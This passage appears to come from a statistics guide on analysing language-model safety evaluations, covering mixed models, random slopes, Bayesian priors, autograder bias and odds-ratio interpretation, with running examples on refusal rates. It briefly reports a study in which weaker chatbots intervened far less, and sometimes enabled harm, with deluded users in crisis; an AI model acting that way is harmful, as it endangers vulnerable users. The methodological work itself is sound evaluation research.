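Comparing six models also means testing 15 pairs. In a simulation of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found that uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. In the MMLU-Pro data, five of the 15 paired tests were significant at the 5% level, and three were still significant after a Holm or Bonferroni correction. With the mixed model, only two were significant after the Bonferroni correction. The third, Mistral-7B-v0.1's lead of 3.8 points over Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.05/15 = 0.0033.

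The two methods disagree slightly because the mixed model estimates a single residual variance for all the models, so every pair has the same standard error, 0.0130. In the paired tests, the standard error ranges from 0.0113 for Yi-6B and its chat version, which tend to get the same questions right, to 0.0140 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. A team that cares about only one pair of models should use the paired test.

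The software's defaults caused less visible problems. With more than 3,000 responses, the R package used to compare the models skips the degrees-of-freedom corrections and uses a normal distribution. The normal approximation is harmless with 1,497 questions, but the running example would have 15,000 responses from only ten personas, so the interval for the overall compliance rate would be too narrow. In an early version of another simulation, `lmer` estimated the variance between clusters as zero even though the simulated data were clustered. If every variance component is estimated as zero, the regression treats all responses as independent and gives the naive standard error, so analysts should check the estimated variance components before trusting the standard errors.

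### Priors and small samples

`lmer` and `glmer` estimate one value for each variance component and then mostly treat it as known. With ten personas, this understates the uncertainty, because the data are compatible with a standard deviation between personas anywhere from 4.5 to 12 points. A Bayesian mixed model instead averages over the plausible values. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each unknown quantity a probability distribution, called a prior. The software combines the priors with the responses to produce an updated distribution, called the posterior. It usually does this by drawing thousands of random samples from the posterior in several separate runs, and the analyst checks that the runs agree.

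Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute present *HiBayES*, a framework and software package for analysing evaluations with mixed models. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, often have small samples because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars (UK AI Security Institute, *HiBayES* summary).

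With so little data, the priors strongly affect the estimates. Luettgau and colleagues mostly use a normal prior for the overall log-odds, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1. This puts 95% of the probability on success rates between roughly 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for many skill tests but not for rare refusal failures. If a model complies with none of 20 harmful requests, the most probable log-odds in a simple regression with this prior still correspond to a compliance rate of about 11%. A true rate of 2% would be almost four standard deviations from the prior mean.

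Priors for the variation between groups can also be too narrow. In one example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 logits, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of 1.8 logits. With thousands of responses, the data easily overrode the prior, but with 20 responses per domain they might not. For the personas in the running example, the same prior would favour standard deviations below about 3 points when the true value is 6, so it would pull estimates for unusual personas too far towards the average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors alone and sees whether they look realistic. This would reveal both problems before any testing.

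One proposed rule treats two models as performing equally well if the narrower of their 95% posterior intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This is hard to defend with small samples. A model with only ten responses has a wide interval, which can easily contain another model's interval even if their true rates are far apart. The rule also ignores the pairing when both models answered the same items. It is better to compute the posterior distribution of the difference between the two models' rates and check whether nearly all of it is close to zero.

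### Tasks that are always or never solved

On many tasks, an agent either succeeds every time or fails every time. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern when they ran each of several models and settings about ten times per task on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Refusal data can look similar. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B's responses to most prompts received the same label all 20 times.

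A logistic regression with a fixed effect for each item fails when a model responds to an item the same way every time. If the model refuses a request in all 50 responses, the best-fitting log-odds of compliance are minus infinity, and the software returns a huge negative number with an even larger standard error. A random intercept for each item keeps the estimate finite by partial pooling. But if most items are refused almost always or almost never, their effects don't follow a normal distribution with a moderate spread.

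Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial regression, which draws each task's success probability from a beta distribution. The regression predicts the distribution's mean, p, and another parameter, φ, controls its shape. When φ is small, most tasks have a success probability near 0 or 1. With a mean of 0.5 and φ = 0.2, for example, about three quarters of tasks have a success probability below 5% or above 95%.

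The beta-binomial regression predicted the GAIA results better than an ordinary binomial one, though a wider prior on the variation between tasks might have narrowed the gap. The binomial regression also had a term for each task, but the prior favoured standard deviations of less than 1 between tasks on the logit scale. At a standard deviation of 0.5 and an average success rate of 50%, 95% of tasks would have success rates between 27% and 73%, so few would be close to 0% or 100%.

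### Graders as another factor

In most large evaluations, a second language model, called an autograder, decides whether each response counts as compliance or refusal. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) includes the autograder in the regression. The simplest version predicts a score from the grader alone. The next adds an effect for the model being evaluated, so the analyst can compare models and check the graders at the same time. Further terms show whether some items get higher scores and whether a grader favours responses from its own model family.

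Dubois and colleagues use partial pooling when there are several graders. Their model draws the human graders' effects from one distribution and the autograders' effects from another, and the difference between the two means shows whether autograders are generally stricter than people. They demonstrate the method on simulated data with three graders of each kind. It works for any number of graders, but three autograders are far too few to estimate how much autograders vary, so the priors would strongly influence the result.

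Simulations by Dubois and colleagues also show why a single agreement score can mislead. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was below zero for the simulated graders, which suggests severe disagreement, but most of the disagreement came from the human graders giving consistently higher scores. Agreement rose substantially when this shift was removed. If every grader scores every model's responses, a constant shift affects all the models equally and has little effect on their ranking. A grader that gives higher scores to models from its own family biases the ranking, and the analyst can only detect this by having other graders score the same responses.

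### A published specification with personas

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used a mixed model to study how chatbots respond to users in psychological distress. They wrote 30 user personas with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and another language model played these users in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Each persona had two versions, one with ordinary distress and one in which the user also held a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious. The user's distress grew during the conversation until they spoke of harming themselves or others. For each turn, a judge model recorded whether the chatbot encouraged the user to seek help.

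For this yes/no outcome, Aquilina and colleagues fitted a logistic mixed model. In lme4 notation, it is:

```
intervention ~ distress_phase * context + trajectory + model + (1 | persona) + (1 | conv)
```

"Context" is whether the user has a delusion, and "trajectory" is how quickly the distress grows. The asterisk includes both effects and their interaction, so the effect of a delusion can change as the distress gets worse. The persona intercept accounts for users who prompt more interventions in all their conversations. The conversation intercept accounts for turns in the same conversation being similar, so the regression doesn't treat 16 turns as 16 independent results. Conversations are nested in personas, but if every conversation has its own label, the formula is the same as for crossed factors.

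At mild distress, a delusion multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.62. In the harm phase, this effect was multiplied by 0.39, so a delusion reduced the odds to about 0.63 times their value without it. These figures are averages over very different models, because the formula has no interaction between model and context. In a separate check, Aquilina and colleagues compared matched pairs of conversations, 90 for each model, and the results are more useful than the pooled odds ratio. In the harm phase, delusions reduced the share of turns with an intervention from 42% to 12% for OLMo-3-7B and from 29% to 6% for Qwen3-30B. The share rose from 63% to 71% for Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened in at least 97% of turns with or without a delusion.

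The formula also assumes that a delusion has the same effect for every persona. If one persona's delusion makes chatbots less cautious than the others do, it can affect all 18 of that persona's delusional conversations (six models and three trajectories). The conversation intercepts treat these 18 shifts as independent, so the standard error of the delusion's effect is probably too small. The effect is likely to differ between personas, since the results varied with the type of delusion, and spiritual delusions drew the most harmful responses from the weaker models.

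The random intercepts also can't account for anything that never varied, such as the single model that played all the users. The judge would have been fixed too, but Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different one. The factor rose from 0.39 to 0.72, and its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.037. The direction was the same, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge, and neither analysis's standard error includes that uncertainty.

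GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never enabled harm in the baseline conversations, so their log-odds of doing so have no finite best estimate, like those of a request that a model always refuses. Aquilina and colleagues flag some of the standard errors for this outcome as unreliable. A random intercept can't help, because model is a fixed effect and its estimates aren't pulled towards a common mean. A Bayesian prior on the model effects would keep the estimates finite, but the estimated gap between these two models and the others would then depend largely on the prior.

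## How many random slopes should a mixed model have?

A mixed model with only random intercepts assumes that a change of condition, such as adding a persona, has the same effect on every request. A random slope lets that effect differ between requests. Leaving out a slope that matters can make the standard error several times too small, but with more slopes than the data can support, the model may fail to converge. Psycholinguists have argued about this choice since 2013.

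### What a missing slope does

Suppose the testers want to know whether stating a persona changes the compliance rate. They send each of the 100 requests 50 times with the line "I'm a nurse" and 50 times without a persona, which gives 10,000 responses. The line raises compliance on some requests, perhaps those about medicines, and lowers it on others. These effects average zero over all requests of this kind, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average compliance rate is still 20% and the variance between requests 0.04.

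An intercept-only regression for these data is:

y(i, c, r) = μ + βx(c) + a(i) + e(i, c, r)

Here x(c) is −0.5 without the persona and +0.5 with it, so β is the effect of the persona. The variance within requests is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, and the regression treats all of it as chance variation between repeats. The standard error of β is therefore √(2 × 0.12/5,000), or 0.7 points.

With a random slope, the regression becomes:

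y(i, c, r) = μ + (β + s(i))x(c) + a(i) + e(i, c, r)

The slope s(i) is the persona's effect on request i minus its average effect, and its variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. Each condition lies half an effect away from the request's average, so the slopes account for 0.0225/4 = 0.0056 of the variance within requests, and the repeats account for the other 0.114. The variance of the estimated effect is 0.0225/100 + 2 × 0.114/5,000 = 0.000271, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

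The intercepts can't replace the slopes, because the intercepts cancel when we subtract one condition's rate from the other's, while the slopes remain in the difference. If the 100 requests happen to include many on which the nurse line raises compliance, the estimated effect will be positive, and testers who write new requests may not find the same effect.

| Repeats per request and condition | Standard error without slope | Correct standard error | False positives without slope |
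|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 5.0 points | 6% |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 2.6 points | 10% |
| 50 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 41% |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 1.5 points | 78% |

More repeats make the problem worse. The intercept-only standard error shrinks towards zero, while the correct one can't fall below 1.5 points (0.15/√100) unless the testers add requests. With 500 repeats, the testers would usually report a significant effect of the persona even though its average effect is zero.

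When every request has the same number of responses in both conditions, the slope version gives the same standard error as Miller's paired calculation. A version with an intercept for each combination of request and persona gives that standard error too. In the running example, these combination effects make the gap between nurse and student vary from request to request with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01), or 14 points.

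### The case for the maximal structure

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argued in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that researchers who test a hypothesis they chose in advance should use the "maximal" structure that the design justifies. If a condition varies within a unit (a person or an item) and the unit has several responses at each level, the regression needs a random slope for that condition. If each unit occurs at only one level, as when each item is either a noun or a verb, a random intercept is enough, because the condition's effect on a single unit can't be observed. The maximal structure also includes the correlations between a unit's intercept and slopes, which capture, for example, whether people who respond slowly also show larger effects.

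They argue mainly that older methods already made this assumption. The by-subject test compares the average effect with its variation between subjects, which amounts to including a slope for subjects. Researchers who switched to mixed models with only intercepts had therefore adopted a weaker standard, often without noticing. Of the 150 articles Barr and colleagues looked at in the *Journal of Memory and Language*, 20 used mixed models. Six of these reported only intercepts, and another six didn't specify their random effects.

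Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 subjects and either 12 or 24 items. Each subject responded once to each item, in one of two conditions, and each item appeared in both conditions across subjects. They drew the variances of the intercepts, slopes and residual at random from the same range, and generated 100,000 datasets for each design. The table gives the false-positive rates of tests at the 5% level when the condition had no average effect.

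| Analysis | 12 items | 24 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed model, intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Mixed model, maximal | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Mixed model, slopes but no correlations | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| By-subject test (F1) | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Both F1 and F2 significant | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Min F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The intercept-only model did worse than a by-subject test that ignores variation between items. With more items, the intercept-only model got worse, while the maximal model improved.

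After Barr and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs so that every method had at most 5% false positives, the maximal model had slightly more power (the probability of detecting a real effect) than the intercept-only model, 59.1% against 53.1% with 24 items. Before the adjustment, the intercept-only model detected a real effect in 93.5% of simulations, against 61.0% for the maximal model, but its rate was inflated because its test was significant about half the time even when there was no effect.

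### Too many parameters

The rule is easy to follow with one condition, but the number of parameters rises quickly with more conditions. If each request has k random effects (an intercept and its slopes), the software must estimate k variances and k(k − 1)/2 correlations, or k(k + 1)/2 parameters. One two-level condition needs three parameters. Three crossed two-level conditions, such as persona stated or not, old or new system prompt, and English or Spanish, need an intercept, three slopes for the conditions and four for their interactions. These eight random effects require 36 parameters for requests. If personas are also random and each occurs with every combination of system prompt and language, they need another ten.

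Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, objected that typical experiments can't support so many parameters. They wrote that after Barr and colleagues published their advice, users of the lme4 discussion list reported more fits that failed to converge, meaning that the software stopped without finding a stable solution. They argue that this usually happens because the data contain too little information to choose between many different solutions, not because the algorithm is at fault.

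A fit can also converge but be unusable because it is singular, meaning the software estimates that some combination of random effects doesn't vary. The simplest cases are a variance of exactly zero and a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. If we plot each request's fitted baseline compliance rate against its fitted persona effect and the points all lie on a line, one number per request describes them as well as two, so the separate slope adds nothing.

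When a model has more than two random effects, a singular fit may show neither zero variances nor perfect correlations. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend principal components analysis, which finds the smallest number of dimensions that account for all the variation in the estimated random effects. They applied it to an experiment on how people follow spoken instructions, with 56 subjects, 32 items and three two-level conditions. The maximal model had 72 random-effect parameters and took 39,004 iterations to converge. Its estimates looked reasonable, but four of the eight dimensions for subjects and five of the eight for items accounted for all the variation.

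Bates and colleagues then simplified the regression by removing all the correlations, then the variances estimated near zero, then any other variances whose removal didn't significantly worsen the fit, starting with the highest-order interactions. Finally, they tested whether to put correlations back. They ended with an intercept for subjects, an intercept and one slope for items, and one correlation. The conclusions about the experimental conditions didn't change, either in this experiment or in three others that Barr and colleagues had analysed.

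These reanalyses show that many slopes in a maximal model can be unnecessary, but they don't support using intercepts alone. Bates and colleagues compared the maximal models with carefully reduced ones, and the reduced model for the instruction experiment still had a slope. They also acknowledge that a nonsignificant variance may not be zero. A regression without the slope calculates its standard error as if that variance were exactly zero, so its interval can be too narrow when a small experiment has failed to detect a real slope.

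### The cost in power

*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) tested whether unnecessary random slopes make real effects harder to detect. In each simulated experiment, 50 people responded to 20 items in both conditions, giving 2,000 response times. The true effect was 25 milliseconds and the residual standard deviation was 300 milliseconds. When effects didn't vary between people or items, the maximal model detected the effect in 36.4% of simulations and the intercept-only model in 45.5%. The maximal model's false-positive rate was 3.0%, below the 5% the test was set to allow.

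The loss occurs because an estimated variance can't be negative. If the true slope variance is zero, the estimate is either zero or too high, so the standard error is too large on average. With only 20 items, the overestimates can be substantial.

Matuschek and colleagues recommend choosing the random-effects structure by backward selection. The analyst starts with the maximal model and removes terms until a further removal would significantly worsen the fit, using a lenient cutoff of p = 0.2 instead of 0.05. In their simulations, this procedure gave more power than the maximal model when slopes were small, especially with 30 people and ten items. Its false-positive rate exceeded 5%, but not by much more than the maximal model's did at its worst.

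Luo and Li (2023), in *A Comparison of Methods for Specifying Optimal Random Effects Structures*, suggest two reasons why these studies reached such different conclusions. Barr and colleagues simulated a much wider range of variances, and they adjusted power for false positives, while Matuschek and colleagues compared unadjusted power. The size of the slopes explains more of the difference than the adjustment does. The adjustment can't explain the result for data simulated without slopes, because the intercept-only model's false-positive rate was 5.1% in that case.

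To compare the studies, we can calculate the share of the estimated effect's variance that comes from slopes. In the simulations by Matuschek and colleagues, chance variation contributes 2 × 300²/1,000 = 180. Slopes with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds contribute 40²/50 for people and 40²/20 for items, together 112, which is 38% of the total variance. The other figures below come from the same calculation, using average variances for Barr and colleagues.

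| Setting | Share of variance from slopes | False positives with intercepts only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matuschek and colleagues, no slopes | 0% | 5% |
| Matuschek and colleagues, slopes of 40 ms | 38% | 12% |
| Matuschek and colleagues, slopes of 120 ms | 85% | 43% |
| Barr and colleagues, 24 items | 92% | 50% |
| Nurse line, 5 repeats | 33% | 10% |
| Nurse line, 50 repeats | 83% | 41% |

The power argument against extra slopes is strongest when chance variation dominates, as it often does when each person sees each item once or twice. Repeats average out chance variation but not slope variation, so a language model evaluation with many repeats resembles the simulations of Barr and colleagues. An unnecessary slope also reduces power less when there are more items. With 100 requests and a true slope variance of zero, it would increase the standard error by only about 3%.

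### Later simulations

Park, Cardwell and Yu (2020), in *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, tested how often the maximal model converges as conditions are added. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting, with 24 subjects, 24 items and one, two or three two-level conditions. When the data contained only random intercepts, the maximal model failed to converge in 0.8% of datasets with one condition, 33.1% with two and 95.4% with three. When the data contained all the random slopes and correlations, it failed in only 4.5% of datasets even with three conditions. This supports the view of Bates and colleagues that failure usually means the model is more complicated than the data. Without the correlations, the model failed in at most 2.3% of datasets in any setting, so estimating the correlations causes most of the convergence failures.

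Frossard and Renaud simulated designs with three conditions of three levels each. Intercept-only models gave false positives in 70–82% of tests of one two-way interaction. The maximal model needed 90 parameters and failed to converge in 9–42% of simulations. They also turned the method of Bates and colleagues into a fixed algorithm, which gave false positives in 19–50% of tests of the three-way interaction because it tends to remove the slopes for high-order interactions first. Bates and colleagues intended an analyst to use judgement at each stage, so the algorithm may do worse than an analyst would. But the result shows that removing the slope for the effect under test can lead to many false positives.

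Frossard and Renaud propose a compromise called gANOVA. It includes every slope but no correlations, and estimates one variance for each condition or interaction, however many levels it has. This reduces the 90 parameters to eight. Its false-positive rates were between 5% and 8%. gANOVA needs a modified version of lme4, but the ordinary package can fit a close substitute, with one random intercept for each unit and another for each combination of unit and condition. For requests in several conditions, this is `(1 | item) + (1 | item:condition)`. The substitute can fail if units differ much less in their baseline than in their effects. This is seldom a problem for refusal data, because requests usually differ a lot in how often models refuse them.

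Luo and Li studied nested data, such as pupils in schools, with 10, 50 or 100 groups. Models with random intercepts but no random slopes gave false positives 8% to 75% of the time for conditions that varied within groups. The maximal model was acceptable overall, and so was selecting a model by testing all the candidate terms at each step. Testing terms in an arbitrary order, or using a selection criterion that strongly penalises complexity, gave slightly too many false positives with only ten groups.

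Luo and Li also studied slopes for control variables, which are conditions that affect the outcome but aren't the subject of the test. Including these slopes increased power, especially in small samples. Barr and colleagues had suggested that such slopes aren't essential if the regression has no interaction between the control variable and the tested condition. The two findings are compatible because Barr and colleagues were concerned with false positives rather than power. If a model doesn't converge, an analyst can therefore drop a control variable's slope, but will lose some precision.

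Omitting random slopes can also lead to a retraction. Frossard and Renaud describe a 2015 study by Fisher and colleagues that linked women's hormone levels to preferences for make-up on photographs of faces. Fisher and colleagues retracted it solely because they had used only random intercepts, and the significance of their main result changed substantially under a fuller random-effects structure.

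### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian mixed model can usually fit the maximal structure because its priors rule out extreme values. Bates and colleagues refitted the instruction experiment this way, with a prior that pulled correlations towards zero. The estimated effects of the conditions were nearly identical to those from lme4. The posterior intervals reached zero for the same variances that their stepwise method had removed.

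They took this as further evidence that the terms were unnecessary. A supporter of maximal models could answer that the Bayesian fit kept all the terms and reached the same conclusions, so there was no need to remove them. Both positions are reasonable for an experiment with 56 subjects. With five or ten personas, though, a Bayesian fit that converges may only be reproducing its prior for the slope variance, so the analyst should check how much the result changes under another prior.

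### What both sides accept

The two sides disagree less than the slogan "keep it maximal" suggests, and neither would accept the 0.7-point standard error for the nurse line. Matuschek and colleagues complain that journals and reviewers enforced the title of Barr and colleagues' paper and overlooked its qualifications. Barr and colleagues advise dropping correlations first if the maximal model doesn't converge, and they found that careful model selection worked almost as well as the maximal model for simple designs. Bates and colleagues say it is essential to include the corresponding slopes in the regression when examining an effect.

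Barr and colleagues and their critics still disagree about whether an analyst may remove the slope for the tested effect when it isn't significant. For a safety evaluation with a few personas, Barr and colleagues have the better argument for keeping it. A test for a persona slope has little power with ten personas, so an analyst who relies on it will often remove a slope that matters and get an interval that is too narrow. There is little reason to insist on including correlations between random effects, or slopes that don't affect the tested comparison.

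Both sides mostly studied response times, which are continuous. Barr and colleagues warn that maximal models converge less often for yes/no outcomes and that their advice may need to change for such data. Refusals are a hard case because a request that the model refuses in all 100 responses provides almost no information about how the nurse line changes that request's log-odds of refusal.

### Slopes for requests and personas

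Evaluators can estimate slopes for requests well because repeats are easy to run. In the nurse example, the observed differences between the two conditions have a variance of about 0.027 across the 100 requests, and chance contributes only 0.0046 of it. The testers can therefore place the slope's standard deviation, which is 15 points, between about 12 and 17 points. With five repeats per condition, the range widens to about 6 to 20. With one repeat, they can't separate the slope from chance, but the table of repeats shows that the intercept-only standard error is then nearly right. Barr and colleagues make an exception to their rule for this case.

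Comparisons between models also need a term, `(1 | item:model)`, for how requests affect models differently. Without it, the standard error of the difference between two of the three models was 0.7 points. If each model's compliance rates deviate from the general pattern by 10 points from request to request, the correct standard error is √(2 × (0.01/100 + 0.106/5,000)), or 1.6 points.

Personas are more difficult. Suppose the testers now compare an old and a new system prompt, using all 100 requests and ten personas with five repeats per combination. The new prompt's effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 15 points and between personas with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of its average effect is:

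0.0225/100 + 0.0025/10 + 2 × 0.114/5,000 = 0.000521

The standard error is 2.3 points. It would be 1.6 without the persona slope and 0.7 without either slope. The effect varies only a third as much between personas as between requests, but the persona slope adds slightly more to the standard error than the request slope does because there are so few personas.

Even without any noise, a standard deviation estimated at 5 points from ten personas is compatible with a true value between 3.4 and 9.1, so the correct standard error could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.3 points. With five personas, the true standard deviation could be between 3 and 14 points.

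If the ten personas are a sample, the testers should still include the persona slope and use a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. With so few personas, it is often better to treat them as fixed, report the prompt's effect for each one, and limit the claim to those ten. The model then drops the random slope for personas and keeps the one for requests. The study of users with delusions had 30 personas, enough to estimate the persona slope that its regression left out.

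Analysts can sometimes avoid choosing which random slopes to include. Standard errors clustered by request and a bootstrap over whole requests both allow for any variation in the effect between requests. The intercept-only reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic used this kind of bootstrap.

### A structure for seven models

*DEPART* (2026) analyses a large multilingual evaluation with a regression that has intercepts for models and languages, plus random intercepts for each pairing of model with language, benchmark with language, and benchmark with model. It omits the three-way interaction between model, language and benchmark. This doesn't bias the standard errors, because the residual absorbs whatever that term would have explained, but it means the residual contains more than noise. On reasoning tasks, the residual has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. MGSM, one of the reasoning benchmarks, has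 250 problems per language, so chance in the choice of problems can account for a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/250), or 3.2 points. Part of the rest is probably the missing interaction.

Tokenizers split words into different numbers of pieces. The regression in *DEPART* also has one random slope, which lets the effect of this number on accuracy differ between models. On reasoning tasks, the average effect was not clearly different from zero, but the slopes accounted for 12.1% of the variance. A rise of one standard deviation in the number of pieces changed a model's accuracy by about 6 points more or less than average. An analysis with only the average effect would have suggested that tokenization doesn't matter.

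However, the slope variance is estimated from only seven models. By the same calculation as for personas, an estimate of 6 points from seven values is compatible with anything from about 4 to 13 points, even before accounting for noise in the individual slopes. *DEPART* also acknowledges that its priors pull the seven slopes strongly towards their average. The evidence that models differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they differ, and the 12.1% isn't a reliable estimate for other sets of models.

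*DEPART* doesn't include by-model slopes for features such as a language's grammatical distance from English, because there was no mechanistic reason to include them and they didn't improve predictions in trial fits. It uses Bayesian estimation partly because maximum-likelihood software often fails to converge on such sparse data.

### Choosing and reporting a structure

The following procedure uses a comparison of two system prompts as an example. Testers should complete the first four steps before they look at the results.

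1. **State the claim and the tested effect.** For example, "The new system prompt lowers compliance with borderline requests, for users like these." This makes requests and personas random and the two prompts fixed.
2. **List the slopes for the tested effect.** Each request and each persona appears under both prompts with several responses, so both need a slope. If the test compared male and female personas instead, requests would need a slope but personas wouldn't, because each persona has only one gender.
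3. **Add intercepts for combinations that have repeats.** Here that means each pair of request and persona. A slope for each pair is also possible, but it matters little to the average effect because there are 1,000 pairs. Leave out any term that has only one response per level.
4. **Count the units.** With fewer than about ten personas, either write more or treat them as fixed and narrow the claim.
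5. **Fit the slopes without correlations.** Code the prompts as −0.5 and +0.5, because the results of a model without correlations depend on the coding. In lme4, the double bar removes the correlations:

```
lmer(comply ~ prompt + (1 + prompt || item) + (1 + prompt || persona)
     + (1 | item:persona), data = responses)
```

6. **Handle failures in a fixed order.** First look for coding errors and for units with very few responses, and allow the software more iterations. Then remove slopes for control variables and for interactions that aren't under test. Keep the slopes for the tested effect until last. If the fit is singular because the persona slope is estimated as zero, report this and don't take it as proof that all personas respond alike.
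7. **Test only the fixed effect.** To get a p-value from a likelihood-ratio test, compare the full regression with one that lacks the average effect of the prompt but keeps all the random slopes. Removing the slopes as well would test a different hypothesis.
8. **Compare the result with a simpler calculation.** Calculate Miller's paired standard error for the difference between the prompts. In the example it is about 1.6 points, which treats the personas as fixed. If the mixed model gives a much smaller figure, it is probably missing a slope for requests.
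9. **Report the structure in full.** Give the formula, the number of requests and personas, the standard deviation of every random effect, and any warnings. "A mixed model with random effects for items and personas" isn't enough, because it could describe a standard error of 0.7 or 2.3 points. State each simplification as an assumption that readers can judge, such as "We assume that the new prompt has the same effect for every persona", and publish the responses and code so that others can fit the alternative.

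## Why do population-averaged and subject-specific estimates differ?

A logistic mixed model and GEE can give different odds ratios for the same persona on the same refusal data, such as 4 and 2, and both can be correct. The mixed model's odds ratio describes the persona's effect on a single request, while the GEE odds ratio compares average compliance rates over all the requests. For yes/no outcomes these are different quantities, so collecting more data won't remove the difference.

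### The two estimands

Let p₀(i) be the probability that the model complies with request i without a persona, and p₁(i) the probability with one. The subject-specific log odds ratio for request i is:

logit p₁(i) − logit p₀(i)

The population-averaged log odds ratio is:

logit E[p₁(i)] − logit E[p₀(i)]

Here E means the average over the population of requests. The word "subject" comes from medicine, where the unit is usually a patient.

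*Comparing RE and PA models*, Sribney's help page for the statistics package Stata, explains the difference using marriage and employment as an example. The subject-specific odds ratio compares a person's odds of having a job when married with the same person's odds when unmarried. The population-averaged odds ratio compares the odds for an average married person with those for an average unmarried person.

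If the persona multiplies the odds by the same factor on every request, the subject-specific log odds ratio is a single number, β, the coefficient in a logistic mixed model. If the effect varies across requests, a mixed model with random slopes estimates its average, E[logit p₁(i) − logit p₀(i)]. Remiro-Azócar, Phillippo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Marginal and conditional summary measures* that this average differs from the population-averaged version only in the order of operations. The subject-specific average takes logits before averaging, while the population-averaged version averages the probabilities first.

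The order makes no difference to a comparison of rates, because the average of the differences always equals the difference between the averages:

E[p₁(i) − p₀(i)] = E[p₁(i)] − E[p₀(i)]

A difference in percentage points, such as the 10-point gap between the nurse and the student, is therefore both the average effect on a request and the effect on the average rate. The same is true of the coefficients in a linear mixed model.

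### Three groups of requests

Suppose a third of the requests are severe, a third are borderline and a third are mild. Without a persona, the model complies with 2% of the severe requests, 20% of the borderline ones and 80% of the mild ones. Adding a persona multiplies the odds of compliance by 4 on every request.

| Requests | Without persona | With persona | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
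| Severe | 2% | 7.5% | 5.5 points | 4 |
| Borderline | 20% | 50% | 30.0 points | 4 |
| Mild | 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 points | 4 |
| Average rate | 34% | 50.6% | 16.6 points | 1.98 |

The population-averaged odds ratio is (0.506/0.494)/(0.34/0.66) = 1.98, even though each of the three requests has an odds ratio of 4. The population-averaged difference in rates, however, is the average of the differences for each request. Those differences are 5.5, 30.0 and 14.1 points, and their average is 16.6 points, the same as the gap between the average rates of 34% and 50.6%.

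There is no confounding here, even though the odds ratio halves when the analyst pools the groups, because the same requests appear with and without the persona. Confounding occurs when the responses in the two conditions also differ in some other way that affects the outcome.

The odds ratio shrinks because the logit scale stretches rates near 0% and 100%. If every request had a compliance rate of 34%, quadrupling the odds would raise the rate to 67%. In the example, two thirds of the requests are near one end of the scale, where quadrupling the odds changes the rate much less, so the average reaches only 50.6%.

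Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. A measure is collapsible if its population value is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues class the difference in rates as directly collapsible, meaning that the weights are the group sizes. The risk ratio, which divides one rate by the other, is also collapsible, but with more complicated weights. In the example, the three groups have risk ratios of 3.8, 2.5 and 1.2. Their simple average is 2.5, but the ratio of the average rates is 1.49, which is the average of the three risk ratios weighted by each group's baseline compliance rate.

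When the persona's effect varies across requests, the subject-specific estimate can show an increase in compliance while the population-averaged estimate shows a decrease. Suppose half the requests have a baseline rate of 2% and the other half 50%, and the persona multiplies the odds by 4 in the first half and by 0.5 in the second. The average log odds ratio is (1.39 − 0.69)/2 = 0.35, which gives a subject-specific odds ratio of 1.4. But the rates change from 2% to 7.5% and from 50% to 33%, so average compliance falls from 26% to 20%, a population-averaged odds ratio of 0.73.

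### How large is the gap?

Zeger, Liang and Albert published a simple approximation in 1988 for logistic models with random intercepts:

β(population-averaged) ≈ β(subject-specific) / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the random intercepts on the logit scale. The approximation works because the logistic curve is very close to the rescaled cumulative normal curve Φ(cx), with c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588. Averaging Φ(cx) over normal random intercepts gives exactly another cumulative normal curve, flatter by a factor of √(1 + c²σ²), where c² ≈ 0.346.

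The table shows the population-averaged odds ratio that corresponds to a subject-specific odds ratio of 4 at each standard deviation. To show how much variation each standard deviation represents, the second column gives the range that contains 95% of the requests' compliance rates if the median rate is 20%.

| Standard deviation between requests | 95% of requests have rates between | Divisor | Population-averaged odds ratio |
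|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 9% and 40% | 1.04 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3% and 64% | 1.16 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 1% and 83% | 1.33 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.5% and 93% | 1.54 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.01% and 99.8% | 2.56 | 1.7 |

The two estimates are nearly equal when intercepts vary little between subjects. In Sribney's worked example, five people have intercepts from −0.2 to 0.2, and the subject-specific odds ratio is 1.822, compared with a population-averaged odds ratio of 1.817.

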